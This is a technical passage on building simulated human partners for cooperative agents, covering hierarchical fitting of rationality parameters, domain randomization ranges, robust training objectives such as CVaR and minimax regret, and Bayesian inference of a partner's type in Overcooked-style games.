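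Fitting each person separately keeps the real differences between people but adds false ones. If everyone has β = 1 and makes 20 choices between options one unit apart, it would not be unusual for one person to choose the better option 11 times and another 18 times. Separate fits would give these two identical people β = 0.2 and β = 2.2. People with β = 3 are more reliable, and 38% of them would make no mistakes in 20 choices. The best-fitting β for a perfect record is infinite, so separate fits would give no usable estimate for them. Seow and colleagues fitted their participants separately, so their estimates are subject to the same problem.

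A hierarchical Bayesian fit estimates the people and the population at the same time. Suppose that log β follows a bell curve in the population, with unknown mean μ and standard deviation σ. If D stands for all the recorded choices and a_it for person i's choice number t, then

$$p(\mu,\sigma,\beta_1,\dots,\beta_n\mid D)\ \propto\ p(\mu,\sigma)\prod_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\mathcal N(\log\beta_i\mid\mu,\sigma^2)\prod_t P(a_{it}\mid\beta_i)\Big]$$

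The last factor is larger when β explains person i's choices well. The bell-curve factor is smaller for values far from everyone else's, so the estimate for a person with few recorded choices stays close to the population mean. The calculation accounts for the scatter expected from 20 noisy choices and attributes only the remaining scatter to real differences between people. In the example where everyone has β = 1, the estimate of σ would approach zero with enough data.

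To create a new partner, the program draws μ and σ from the fitted posterior distribution, then draws β from the bell curve they define. Reusing the individual estimates would make the partners too similar, because the fit has pulled those estimates closer together than real people are. *Physical AI* recommends the posterior from a calibration as a source of both central values and spread when engineers randomize physics.

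A hierarchical fit needs many choices from many people in the same game, and its results depend on the shape the designer assumes for the population. If listeners are either literal or sophisticated, fitting a bell curve to them would produce many simulated listeners who are somewhere in between. A mixture of types avoids this problem, although Franke and Degen gave all their types the same rationality parameter for convenience. If the model omits a real influence on people's choices, such as a habit, the fit may attribute its effects to variation in β. The volunteers may also differ from the agent's future users.

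More data will not fix a bad model. Fitted populations can also vary too little, as Knott and colleagues found with their simulated partners. *Physical AI* warns that the recordings used to fit a simulator cannot also show that the fit is accurate. A fair check of a fitted population would hold out all the data from some people, not just some of everyone's choices, and test whether the fitted distribution predicts how much the held-out people vary.

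Even a good fit does not show that the model captures how people think. *High Performance on a Pragmatic Task* (2023) cautions that a high score in a reference game may not come from successful reasoning, and recommends asking participants how they reached their answers. A simulated partner that matches people's scores through a different process may stop behaving like them when the task changes.

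### Choosing by hand and widening automatically

When there are no suitable data, designers choose ranges by hand, usually by trial and error. Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019), in *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*, tested how much this choice matters for two simulated walking robots. They trained policies in one physics simulator and tested them in another, which stood in for the real world. A search procedure adjusted the mean and variance of each randomized parameter, retrained the policy, and kept the settings that scored well in the second simulator. The optimized distribution raised performance over the starting one by an average of 102% for one robot and 80% for the other, over five runs each. The starting distribution was a default that gave every parameter the same variance, so the result shows how much a careless choice can hurt performance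 but is little evidence of how well an expert's choice would do.

The same search with human partners would be expensive, because every candidate distribution requires training a new agent and then recruiting people to play with it. The search would also favour distributions that produce agents suited to the particular people recruited.

Automatic domain randomization needs no contact with the target system. OpenAI introduced it in 2019 to train a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube. Training begins with a single setting of the simulator. At intervals, the program fixes one parameter at the edge of its current range and measures the policy's performance. It moves the edge outwards if performance is above a threshold and back if performance falls below a lower one, so conditions get harder only as the policy improves. *Physical AI* reports that the real hand solved 6 out of 10 cubes that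 needed 15 face rotations, and 2 out of 10 of the hardest cubes, which needed 26. The system also relied on a cube fitted with sensors, a conventional program that chose the rotations, and months of training.

This method would need changes before it could produce human partners. An unreliable partner limits the team's score whatever the agent does, whereas a cube with unusual friction can still be solved. If the threshold is a fixed number of soups, the range of β will stop expanding downwards when no agent could reach that number, which may exclude some real beginners. The range can expand upwards almost without limit, because an agent that copes with β = 5 will usually cope with β = 20, but this adds almost no new behaviour. Comparing the agent's score with the best score any agent could achieve with that partner would be fairer, but estimating that best score takes a separate training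 run for each partner tested. The procedure also does not account for how common each kind of person is, so it can set the edges of the range but not the distribution within it.

### Traits that go together

Most programs draw each parameter independently, which treats a person's traits as unrelated. Suppose that planning depth and motor skill both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.5. Fewer than 1 person in 100 will be in the top fifth for planning and the bottom fifth for skill. Independent draws put 4 in 100 in that group, and another 4 in 100 in the bottom fifth for planning and the top fifth for skill. The agent then spends part of its training on combinations that are rare in people, which leaves less for the common ones.

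An agent trained with independent draws also learns to ignore useful evidence. If clumsy cooks tend to plan only one step ahead, an agent that sees its partner fumble a dish should expect short-sighted choices as well. But when the traits are independent in training, fumbling doesn't predict planning, so the agent has no reason to learn the connection. Both *Physical AI* and Vuong and colleagues recommend modelling such dependencies between physical parameters. *Physical AI* gives the example of a surface's appearance and its friction, which both depend on the material.

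The size of these correlations in people is mostly unknown, and the findings are mixed. Georganas and colleagues gave students five tests, including a short IQ test and a memory test, and found that the scores generally did not predict a student's level. They also cite an experiment with 67 people in which those with better short-term memory more often found the best reply in games that require several steps of reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.25. In reference games, Mayn found that logical reasoning and the ability to reason about other people's mental states predicted performance, while working memory did not. A hierarchical fit can estimate correlations if it uses a joint bell curve instead of separate ones. Five parameters have ten correlations, so this takes many more people than estimating the averages. A designer without that much data could draw whole sets of parameters from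 the people already fitted and add a little noise, which roughly preserves the correlations between parameters.

### Separating rationality from preferences

To fit β to behaviour, the designer must specify what the person wants, which behaviour alone cannot determine. *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) describes a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions. Many different pairs of reward function and planner produce the same actions. For example, someone who always takes the best route home may want to get home and plan rationally, may want to avoid home and always choose the worst action for that goal, or may want nothing and follow the route by reflex.

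The Boltzmann rule has the same problem, because doubling β and halving every value leaves the behaviour unchanged, as does reversing the signs of β and every value. No amount of data from these choices could distinguish the possibilities. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either. If simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward, the absurd explanations are about as simple as the sensible one. They conclude that anyone who infers preferences has to add assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong.

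In a cooperative game, designers usually assume that the partner wants the team to score. This assumption makes β measurable, but it also makes any other preference look irrational. Suppose that fetching a dish is worth one unit more to the team than fetching an onion, and that a cook dislikes carrying dishes by exactly one unit. The cook is indifferent and picks each job half the time. A designer who assumes that the cook cares only about the score will infer β = 0. If the team then moves to a kitchen where the dish is worth three units more than the onion, the fitted model still predicts that the cook will pick each job half the time. But if the cook's true β is 2, the cook fetches the dish 98% of the time.

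Recording the cook in both kitchens would expose that error, since no one with β = 0 chooses so consistently. But the recordings would not prove that the cook dislikes dishes. Someone who cares only about the score but pays more attention when the stakes are higher could make the same choices, as in the models where β depends on the situation. These two explanations can give different predictions for a third kitchen, so the designer has to choose between them or include both kinds of cook in the population.

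## Does a wide range protect against the worst partner, or only raise the average?

An agent trained with both kinds of cook may still serve one much better than the other. Standard randomization maximizes the average score, so widening the range protects the worst-served partner only if that partner also has enough weight in training or the designer replaces the average with another objective.

### Four objectives

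The first is the mean return, in which each partner's J(π, θ) counts in proportion to its share p(θ) of the population:

$$\text{mean}(\pi)=\sum_\theta p(\theta)\,J(\pi,\theta)$$

The worst-case return ignores the shares and counts only the partner with whom the agent scores lowest:

$$\text{worst}(\pi)=\min_\theta J(\pi,\theta)$$

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure best known from finance, lies between the two. It is the mean return over the worst-served fraction α of partners:

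$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi)=\min_{w}\sum_\theta w(\theta)\,J(\pi,\theta)\quad\text{with}\quad 0\le w(\theta)\le\frac{p(\theta)}{\alpha},\quad \sum_\theta w(\theta)=1$$

Here w is the least favourable set of weights that gives no partner more than 1/α times its real share. The weighted average is the ordinary mean when α = 1 and the worst case when α is very small.

Regret compares the agent's score with the best score that any policy could reach with the same partner, J*(θ). Minimax regret looks for the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest:

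$$\min_\pi\ \max_\theta\ \big[J^*(\theta)-J(\pi,\theta)\big]$$

An example with two kinds of kitchen partner shows how much the choice matters. Attentive partners step aside when the agent approaches, while hesitant ones freeze until it has gone. Policy A always takes the shortest route and relies on the partner to move. Policy B takes longer routes that never need the partner to move, and policy C mixes the two. The agent can use only these three policies, and the scores below are invented.

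| Policy | With attentive partners | With hesitant partners | Mean if 10% are hesitant | Worst case | CVaR, worst 20% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 50 | 70 |
| B | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 30 |
| C | 85 | 45 | 81 | 45 | 65 | 25 |

Training for the mean produces A, which fails completely with one partner in ten, while training for the worst case produces B. Minimax regret selects C, which scores 15 points below the best possible score with attentive partners and 25 below it with hesitant ones.

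If a share h of partners is hesitant, the mean scores of A, B and C are 100 − 100h, 70 and 85 − 40h. C overtakes A when h passes 25%, and B overtakes C when h passes 37.5%. Below 25%, A still has the highest mean, so including hesitant partners in the range changes nothing. The agent may meet thousands of them in training and still learn to ignore them, because adapting to them would lower its total score with everyone else by more than it would raise its total score with them.

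These shares are often a by-product of how the program draws its parameters. In the earlier example, changing how the draws were spaced raised the share of unreliable partners from 10% to 81%, while β still ranged from 1 to 20. An agent trained for average performance could learn to neglect unreliable partners when they make up 10% of the draws and to cater to them when they make up 81%.

CVaR gives a designer some control over this. With 10% hesitant partners, the worst-served fifth of the population under policy A is half hesitant, so CVaR at α = 20% gives the same result as a mean with 50% hesitant partners. CVaR favours B for any α below about 27%, C from there to 40%, and A above that. Rajeswaran and colleagues used this objective in 2016 to train simulated robots. Their method, EPOpt, ran the policy in a batch of randomly drawn simulators and updated it only on the worst-scoring runs,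 such as the bottom tenth. Using the bottom tenth takes ten runs for every one the policy learns from. Human-like partners who err at random also have some bad games by chance, so the worst tenth of games is not the same as the worst tenth of partners. The program has to play several games with each partner to identify the worst partners.

The worst case and minimax regret don't depend on the shares, so they are sensitive to the edges of the range. Suppose the designer adds a partner who does almost nothing, with whom A scores 3, B scores 4 and C scores 5. Training for the worst case now produces C, which scores 1 point more than B with the idle partner but 25 points less with every hesitant one. Regret is less easily distorted by the idle partner, because all three policies score within 2 points of each other with that partner.

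The right objective depends on how much harm a failure does and who suffers it. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) suggests maximizing the worst-case return in settings such as surgery, where a team must not fall below a certain standard, and minimizing regret where the aim is to avoid decisions much worse than the best available.

### Adjusting the weights during training

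Villin and colleagues train the agent as if an opponent chose how much weight each partner gets. Training starts with equal weight on every partner. At each step, the program estimates the agent's score with the partners and shifts weight towards those with whom the agent scores lowest or has the largest regret. It then improves the agent's policy by reinforcement learning under the current weights.

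For a finite game with a finite set of partners, it makes no difference whether the policy or the weights come first:

$$\max_\pi\min_w\sum_\theta w(\theta)J(\pi,\theta)=\min_w\max_\pi\sum_\theta w(\theta)J(\pi,\theta)$$

There is therefore a least favourable set of weights and a policy that is optimal against it. If the real weights differ, that policy's average return can only stay the same or rise. The policy also has the best possible worst-case return, because an average is lowest when all the weight is on the partner it serves worst. The same reasoning applies to regret.

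Even if the least favourable weights are known in advance, training has to keep changing the weights in response to the agent's weaknesses. In the kitchen example, the least favourable share of hesitant partners for regret is 37.5%. An agent minimizes its worst-case regret by playing C in three-quarters of its games and B in the rest, which gives an expected regret of 18.75 with both kinds of partner. But B and C have the same mean when the share is fixed at 37.5%, so an agent trained on that share might settle on B alone and have a regret of 30 with attentive partners.

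The first experiment used a three-round prisoner's dilemma, a game small enough that every quantity can be calculated exactly. In each round, the players get 4 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The agent trained with nine simple partners, including one that always cooperates, one that always defects and one that copies its opponent's last move. The team then tested it with 512 random variations on those nine.

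| Partners | Objective in training | Average score | Score with worst partner | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Mean, equal weights | 8.54 | 2.00 | 4.97 |
| Training | Worst-case return | 7.69 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Training | Minimax regret | 8.23 | 2.26 | 3.79 |
| Test | Mean, equal weights | 8.07 | 2.48 | 5.63 |
| Test | Worst-case return | 8.34 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Test | Minimax regret | 7.96 | 2.78 | 4.35 |

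With the training partners, each agent did best on the measure it had trained for. The worst-case agent gave up many points with other partners to secure its minimum of 3, which is what a player earns by defecting in every round against a partner who does the same. Training shifted most of the weight to the partner that always defects, so the agent stopped meeting cooperative partners and never learned how to respond to them. Its regret of 9 matches what each of two such agents would lose by defecting against each other (3 points each) instead of cooperating (12 each). Villin and colleagues point out that another policy might have the same worst case and do much better with everyone else, but the worst-case objective doesn't reward finding it.

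The second experiment used a version of Overcooked in which each cook sees only part of the kitchen. The ten training partners differed in two parameters, the weight each gave to the other player's reward and how strongly it avoided losses. They had learned the game in small separate groups, which gave them different habits. The test partners were ten more agents produced in the same way, plus the standard partners from Melting Pot, a public set of multi-agent tests. The scores are averages over two kitchens and three training runs.

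| Partners | Objective in training | Average score | Score with worst partner | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Mean, equal weights | 210 | 97 | 358 |
| Training | Worst-case return | 267 | 225 | 266 |
| Training | Minimax regret | 232 | 144 | 231 |
| New population | Mean, equal weights | 151 | 34 | 327 |
| New population | Worst-case return | 196 | 66 | 266 |
| New population | Minimax regret | 172 | 65 | 248 |
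| Melting Pot | Mean, equal weights | 172 | 106 | 228 |
| Melting Pot | Worst-case return | 274 | 225 | 118 |
| Melting Pot | Minimax regret | 207 | 149 | 187 |

Both worst-case methods beat equal weighting on every measure, including the training average. The objective can't explain their higher training average, because equal weighting maximizes exactly that average and should score highest on it if training finds the best policy. Its learning curves show that in one kitchen it never learned to work with at least one of its partners. Villin and colleagues suggest that shifting the weights speeds up learning by acting as a curriculum. Some of the advantage in the table therefore comes from faster learning, and longer training might bring back the trade-off seen in the prisoner's dilemma. Minimax regret may have come second because the team had only rough estimates of the best possible score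 with each partner.

The worst-case agent's lowest score fell from 225 with its training partners to 66 with the new population. This is still about twice what equal weighting achieved, but the method's guarantee covers only the partners in the training set. Villin and colleagues extend the guarantee to similar partners. Let ε be a bound on how much a new partner's action probabilities differ from those of some training partner, adding up the differences over all actions in the situation where they are largest. In a game of T steps, where the largest reward in a single step is r, the worst-case return falls by less than

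$$\tfrac12\,\epsilon\,T^2\,r$$

This bound is too loose to be useful in practice. In the prisoner's dilemma test, ε was 0.5, T was 3 and r was 5, so the bound allows a fall of 11.25 points, although the agent had only 3 to lose. In a 400-step cooking game with 20 points per soup, even ε = 0.001 allows a fall of 1,600 points.

### Finding hard partners who still cooperate

Villin and colleagues reweight a fixed list of partners. A more ambitious method would search for new partners that expose the agent's weaknesses, as adversarial training does in other fields. In a cooperative game, an unrestricted search quickly finds a partner who blocks the serving area, and every policy scores zero with that partner.

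Switching to regret removes this partner from consideration, because the best possible score with it is also zero. But the search can still find partners that sabotage the game more selectively. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes partners that learn a secret handshake. Such a partner begins with an arbitrary sequence of moves, cooperates fully with anyone who responds correctly, and sabotages the game with everyone else. The best possible score with this partner is high and the agent's score is near zero, so the regret is very large, although no real cook behaves like this.

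The difficulty extends beyond one training method. In *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate*, Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024) prove that an agent can't be sure of cooperating with strangers, even if each stranger does nearly as well as it could have done by sticking to the best single action in hindsight, and any two of them cooperate well with each other. The strangers may still depend on a convention that outsiders don't know, such as an opening sequence of actions that players use to signal what they want. The agent needs either recordings of the strangers playing together or stronger assumptions about how they behave. Adversarial training therefore needs a limit on which partners the adversary may produce.

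Chaudhary and colleagues set this limit with a generative model in a method called GOAT (Generative Online Adversarial Training). They trained the model as in GAMMA, on 100,000 games between simulated cooks, and then froze it. A small adversary network chooses z, the list of numbers that sets a partner's style, and the model turns it into a partner. The partner plays one game with a copy of itself and another with the agent, and the difference between the scores serves as an estimate of regret:

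$$\text{regret}(z)\approx V(\pi_z,\pi_z)-V(\pi_z,\pi)$$

V is the expected score of a pair and π_z is the partner's policy. The adversary learns to choose values of z with high regret, while the agent learns to do better with those partners. Since the adversary can't change the model, it can only choose among styles the model learned from cooperative games. As the agent mastered one region of styles, the adversary moved to another.

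The estimate may be far too low, because a partner can score much worse with its own copy than with the best possible teammate. A cook who only fetches onions would do badly with a copy of itself, since neither would serve any soup, but could do very well with a cook who serves. The estimate would understate how well an agent could do with this cook, so the adversary would rarely choose it, even though specialists like this are among the partners an agent most needs to complement.

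The team recruited 40 people online to play with GOAT and five other agents in two of the harder kitchens. In one, GOAT's score did not differ significantly from that of GAMMA, the previous best method, and the team thinks both were close to the maximum. In the other, where players could make soup from either onions or tomatoes, GOAT scored 38% higher than the previous best. The paper reports extremely small p-values for this kitchen, one of them about 10⁻¹⁸⁰. Single rounds with 40 people could hardly produce a p-value that small, so the tests probably counted many observations from each person as independent. The human results also compare only average scores, so we can't tell from them whether the gains went to the people who did worst with the other agents.

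Chaudhary and colleagues also trained a version whose adversary minimized the team's score instead of maximizing regret. This adversary mostly chose partners from one region of styles, where they did things like stand still in a corner, and the resulting agent did worse with a behaviour clone of human play. Freezing the model had kept partners from sabotaging the team, but they could still be incompetent. A designer who samples β and planning depth would face the same problem, because an adversary that minimizes the score would choose the lowest values allowed. The equivalent of GOAT for cognitive models would be to search for high regret inside a plausible range of θ, with the advantage that the designer could see which traits the agent handles poorly.

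### When the hard partner is missing from the population

No choice of weights helps with a kind of partner that the population doesn't contain. *POPGEN* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) generates partners by asking a language model to describe different ways to play, such as a cook who specializes in taking onions to the pot. The language model then writes a program for each description and revises it until the partner behaves as described. The agent trains more often with the partners it does badly with. The team tested the agent in four games with hand-written partners that the language model had never seen, and reported its score with the worst of them.

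In Overcooked, the new method's worst-partner score averaged 31 points, or about one and a half soups. Agents trained by self-play or fictitious co-play scored 0. Of the other two methods, the one that rewards partners for acting differently from each other scored 2, and the one that trains them to be incompatible with each other scored 11. The new method also had the highest worst-partner score in the other three games, though only barely in two of them. Its five Overcooked runs varied so much (the standard deviation was 45) that a single training run offers little assurance of a high worst-partner score. All the test partners were scripted, so it is unknown whether people would benefit.

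Weighting training toward difficult partners was not enough. The method that scored 2 also does this, but its agents rarely put onions in the pot. Almost every partner in the self-play and fictitious co-play populations fetched onions, so the agents trained with them never needed to do this job and could not take it over when a test partner left it to them.

Teiletche and colleagues also varied the number of distinct behaviours, duplicating some partners to keep the population at eight. With one or two behaviours, every trained agent failed completely with at least one test partner. From three behaviours upwards, the worst-partner score rose sharply, to as much as 39 on average. The average score across all test partners improved up to four behaviours and then levelled off. In this game, a wider population protected against the worst partner by adding kinds of behaviour that had been missing.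 Adding more values of β would not have had this effect if every partner still fetched onions.

### The cost of a wider range

Robotics researchers have measured the effect of too wide a range. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026) trained walking policies for a 100-kilogram humanoid robot with three ranges of physical parameters, then measured in simulation how closely each policy followed commands to walk forward.

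| Range | Friction and mass, relative to standard values | Longest control delay | Error in forward speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.8 to 1.2 | 5 ms | 0.345 m/s |
| Reference | 0.6 to 1.4 | 10 ms | 0.201 m/s |
| Wide | 0.4 to 1.6 | 15 ms | 0.265 m/s |

Compared with the reference range, the wide range increased the error by about a third and the narrow one by about 70%. Sideways speed and turning were about the same for all three, so the error increased in only one part of the task. Cha and colleagues attribute the worse performance with very wide ranges to conservative behaviour. Lee (2026) gives the same explanation in the lecture notes *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*: a policy trained on very different dynamics may favour actions that are safe in all of them, and will then be cautious even on a standard robot.

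A wide range may have drawbacks besides caution. Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, trained three learning algorithms on 18 simulated control tasks with no randomization and with four ranges of increasing width. The two widest ranges covered all the conditions of the harder test, but did not consistently beat the narrower ones. In a task where a simulated finger spins an object, the narrowest range worked well even though every test condition lay outside it. Hamed and colleagues suggest that a wide range makes the task harder to learn and leaves less practice for each part of the range. Their results come from the best training run for each setting, so a typical run might show a different pattern.

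Both drawbacks should apply to simulated partners, because the training objective is the same. Policy B in the kitchen example is cautious in this way. It is safe with everyone, but with attentive partners it scores 30 points below the best possible score. An agent that spends half its training with partners whose β is near 0 also gets half as much practice with competent ones. An agent that can adjust to each partner would lose less, since it wouldn't have to treat everyone the same way.

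But caution is less reliable with people than with physics, because whether it is safe depends on how the partner behaves. A robot unsure of the friction can take shorter steps without making the floor more slippery. If an agent unsure of its partner always gives way, and the partner does the same, both can end up waiting. An agent trained mostly with assertive partners could therefore learn a kind of caution that fails with timid ones.

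Measurement, the usual remedy, also works less well for partners. Lee advises engineers to measure the important physical properties first, then randomize only what remains uncertain. A particular robot has one mass, so measuring it better allows a narrower range. People differ in planning depth and reliability, and an agent that works with strangers will encounter many of these differences. With better data on the population, engineers could remove implausible partners and correct the weights on the rest, but the range would not shrink to a single value.

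The numbers don't transfer, because nothing links 40% more friction to any particular change in β. The closest evidence for partners is a test by Teiletche and colleagues, in which going from four to eight behaviours did not noticeably lower the average score. But all eight partners were trying to make soup in recognizable ways, so the test did not include the extremes that a wide range of cognitive parameters can produce.

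## Can the agent work out which kind of partner it has?

An agent with memory can test its partner, which none of the three kitchen policies does. It can start with the shortest routes (policy A) and watch whether the partner steps aside. If the partner does, the agent keeps using those routes. If the partner freezes, the agent switches to the routes that never need the partner to move (policy B). Suppose this test takes a tenth of the game and always identifies the partner correctly. The agent then scores 100 with attentive partners and 63 with hesitant ones, because it scores nothing with them during the test. With 10% hesitant partners, its mean is 96.3, compared with 90 for A. Its largest regret is 7, compared with 25 for the best of the three fixed policies. Its mean stays the highest until more than 81% of partners are hesitant.

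The test uses up part of the game, so B still has the better worst case (70 against 63). The test must also require the partner to move, because attentive and hesitant people look the same otherwise. An agent that begins with B therefore learns nothing about its partner. Finally, the game has to be long enough. If the test takes half the game, the score with hesitant partners falls to 35 and the largest regret rises to 35, which is worse than B or C.

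### Memory without identification

Memory can help even if the agent never finds out what it is dealing with. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, give a very small example from control theory. A controller has to bring a quantity x back to zero by adding a correction u at each step:

$$x_{t+1}=a\,x_t+u_t,\qquad a=1.1\ \text{or}\ a=-1.1$$

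Without a correction, the magnitude of x grows by 10% each step, and x also changes sign each step if a is negative. A memoryless linear controller sets u to a fixed multiple k of the current x, which stabilizes the system only if a + k lies between −1 and 1. This requires k to be between −2.1 and −0.1 for a = 1.1, and between 0.1 and 2.1 for a = −1.1. These ranges do not overlap, so no such controller stabilizes both systems.

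A controller that remembers one earlier value can stabilize both systems with the same rule, u = −0.21 times the previous x, without determining the sign of a. Two uncorrected steps multiply x by a², which is 1.21 for both systems, so a correction based on the previous value pushes x toward zero in either case. Starting from 1, the size of x goes 1.1, 1.0, 0.87, 0.75 and keeps shrinking.

Fujinami and colleagues also prove that standard training finds the best limited-memory controller, but only if the randomized systems are similar enough and training starts from a controller that already stabilizes all of them. To find that starting point, they lengthen the memory gradually.

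### How much an ideal agent loses by not knowing

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) analyzes domain randomization in general, modeling it as a latent Markov decision process. This process has M simulators with the same situations, actions and rewards but different rules for what happens next. At the start of each episode, the program picks a simulator at random, and the agent plays in it for H steps without being told which one it is. For partners, each simulator is the game combined with one setting of θ.

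Training looks for the policy with the highest average return over the M simulators, as before, but the policy may now use everything that has happened in the episode so far. Chen and colleagues assume that training succeeds completely. They then ask how far this optimal history-dependent policy falls short of the best policy for the true case:

$$\text{Gap}(\pi)=V^{*}_{\text{true}}-V^{\pi}_{\text{true}}$$

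V* is the return of a policy designed for the true case, and V^π is the return of the trained policy. Their difference is the regret from the previous section, with the real partner as the comparison. The reward at each step is between 0 and 1, so the difference cannot exceed H.

| Condition | Order of the gap over H steps |
|---|---|
| Every two simulators differ clearly in at least one situation, and the agent can recover from mistakes | log³H |
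| Some simulators may be nearly alike, and the agent can recover from mistakes | √H, apart from a logarithmic factor |
| Some mistakes are permanent | up to H |

Recovery means the agent can get from any situation to any other in a limited expected number of steps. In the first two rows, the loss per step shrinks towards zero as the episode gets longer. Chen and colleagues also prove that when simulators may be nearly alike, every policy's worst-case loss grows at least as fast as √H.

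The proof for distinguishable simulators uses a simple strategy. The agent goes to situations where the candidates behave differently, rules out those that don't match its partner's behavior, then plays the best response to the one that remains. Suppose this strategy never scores more than C below the best response to any candidate. The trained policy has the best average score, so its average gap from the best response is at most C too. No gap can be negative, so its gap with any one of M equally likely candidates is at most M × C. If the candidates are not equally likely, the bound is C divided by the candidate's share of the draws. For a partner who makes up 1% of the draws, the trained policy's gap is therefore only guaranteed to be at most 100 × C, compared with C for the simple strategy.

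When simulators are nearly alike, the agent may be unable to identify the true one in time. The proof then uses an optimistic strategy, in which the agent acts as if it were in the most rewarding simulator that still fits what it has seen, and switches to another when that simulator's predictions fail.

These results describe how losses grow, so they are little help in estimating the loss in a single cooking game. At H = 400, log³H is about 215 and √H is 20. The log³H rate is better for very long games, but it gives the larger number until H reaches about 24 million. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) tightens the bound for distinguishable simulators to the order of log(MH), which is about 8 for ten simulators and 400 steps. But the bound also contains a factor of M³, which is 1,000 for ten simulators and already exceeds the game's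 maximum score of 400 points.

### What the conditions mean for people

The analysis assumes that some setting of θ in the sampled range reproduces how the person plays. With continuous parameters, the program will almost never draw exactly that setting, so Chen and colleagues require that draws close to it have some probability and that the agent's score changes smoothly near it. The bound gets weaker as close draws become less likely.

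Many encounters with people are short. An agent that helps a customer for two minutes may spend most of that time working out what kind of person it is helping, whereas a household robot may work with the same person for years.

Permanent mistakes do more damage than short encounters, because extra time can't fix them. In Chen and colleagues' example, the agent first chooses among M options. In each simulator, a different option leads to a reward at every later step, and the others lead to no reward for the rest of the episode. The simulators look identical until the agent has chosen, so with ten simulators it chooses wrong nine times in ten, however good its memory is. People can create similar situations. A cook who sees the agent ruin the first soup may stop handing it ingredients, and the agent then can't show that it has adjusted.

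The agent may also not test for rare partners. Another of Chen and colleagues' examples, applied here to 400 steps, has two actions. The familiar action always earns 0.5 points per step. The unusual one earns less than 0.25 with 1,604 types of partner and 1 with the single remaining type. Trying the unusual action once loses more than 0.25 points with each common type, or more than 401 points summed across those types, and gains at most 200 with the rare type. The policy with the best average therefore never tries it, and earns 200 points with the rare partner when 400 were possible.

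People also change during an encounter, whereas a latent Markov decision process fixes the simulator for the whole episode. A designer can handle this by simulating the person's learning and treating what they have learned so far as part of the situation. But the bounds require that the agent be able to return to every earlier situation, which may no longer be possible because people can't unlearn things on request.

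### What one mistake reveals

For rationality, the inference can be worked out by hand. Suppose a partner has either β = 0.5 or β = 3, with equal probability, and chooses between two options that differ in value by 1. The Boltzmann rule gives these probabilities:

| Choice | If β = 0.5 | If β = 3 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better option | 62% | 95% | 1.5 to 1 for β = 3 |
| Worse option | 38% | 5% | 8 to 1 for β = 0.5 |

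By Bayes' rule, the agent multiplies its current odds by the ratio in the last column:

$$\frac{P(\beta=0.5\mid \text{choice})}{P(\beta=3\mid \text{choice})}=\frac{P(\beta=0.5)}{P(\beta=3)}\times\frac{P(\text{choice}\mid\beta=0.5)}{P(\text{choice}\mid\beta=3)}$$

After one error, the probability that the partner has β = 0.5 rises from 50% to 89%. About five correct choices cancel this, since each multiplies the odds of β = 3 by 1.53, and 1.53⁵ is about 8.4. Starting from even odds, two errors in a row bring the probability of β = 0.5 to 98%, while reaching 95% for β = 3 takes seven correct choices in a row. A partner with β = 3 also makes occasional errors, so the agent needs about ten choices on average to reach 95% with such a partner. It needs seven or eight with a partner who has β = 0.5.

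The difference in value matters as much as the number of choices. If the options differ by 0.1, an error favours the lower β by only 1.15 to 1. If they differ by 3, an error favours it by about 1,500 to 1, because a partner with β = 3 almost never makes such a large mistake. To learn its partner's β quickly, an agent should look for choices with high stakes. But a single wrong key press will then make a person look almost certainly irrational, because the Boltzmann rule has no separate term for accidental key presses.

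The calculation also treats every choice as independent, and Laidlaw and Dragan object to the Boltzmann rule for the same reason. A cook who walks past the better pot five times may have one habit, but the formula treats this as five separate errors and gives odds of about 32,000 to 1 in favor of β = 0.5. Updating their distribution over whole policies would avoid this but is harder to compute.

The agent can use the same update to infer what a person is trying to do. In *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), a robot watches a person move and calculates which task they are heading for. Each step that brings the person closer to a task makes that task more probable, and β, which the designers set, controls by how much. If β is unknown, the robot needs an estimate of it to decide how much weight to give each step. *The Effect of Modeling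 Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that fitting β gave better inferences about simulated people's aims than assuming β = 1, especially when the people were noisy. If β has to be assumed, a low value is safer, because a high one can make the robot treat a person's mistakes as preferences and become overconfident in them. If the person never makes mistakes, no other aim explains their behavior better than the true one, whatever β the robot assumes.

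### What a recurrent network does instead

Agents in Overcooked rarely calculate these odds. Most designers instead give the agent a recurrent network, which keeps a list of numbers and updates it with each new observation. They don't train the network to estimate β directly, but if partners differ in lasting ways that affect which action earns the most reward, training rewards the network for storing information that distinguishes them. A perfect network would act as if it had performed the Bayesian update.

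Some evidence suggests that an agent's network stores information about its partner. Zhang and colleagues trained their agent to predict what would happen next in the game, and found that they could infer a partner's skill level from the internal representation used for the predictions. This shows that the representation contains information about skill, but not that the agent uses it to choose actions.

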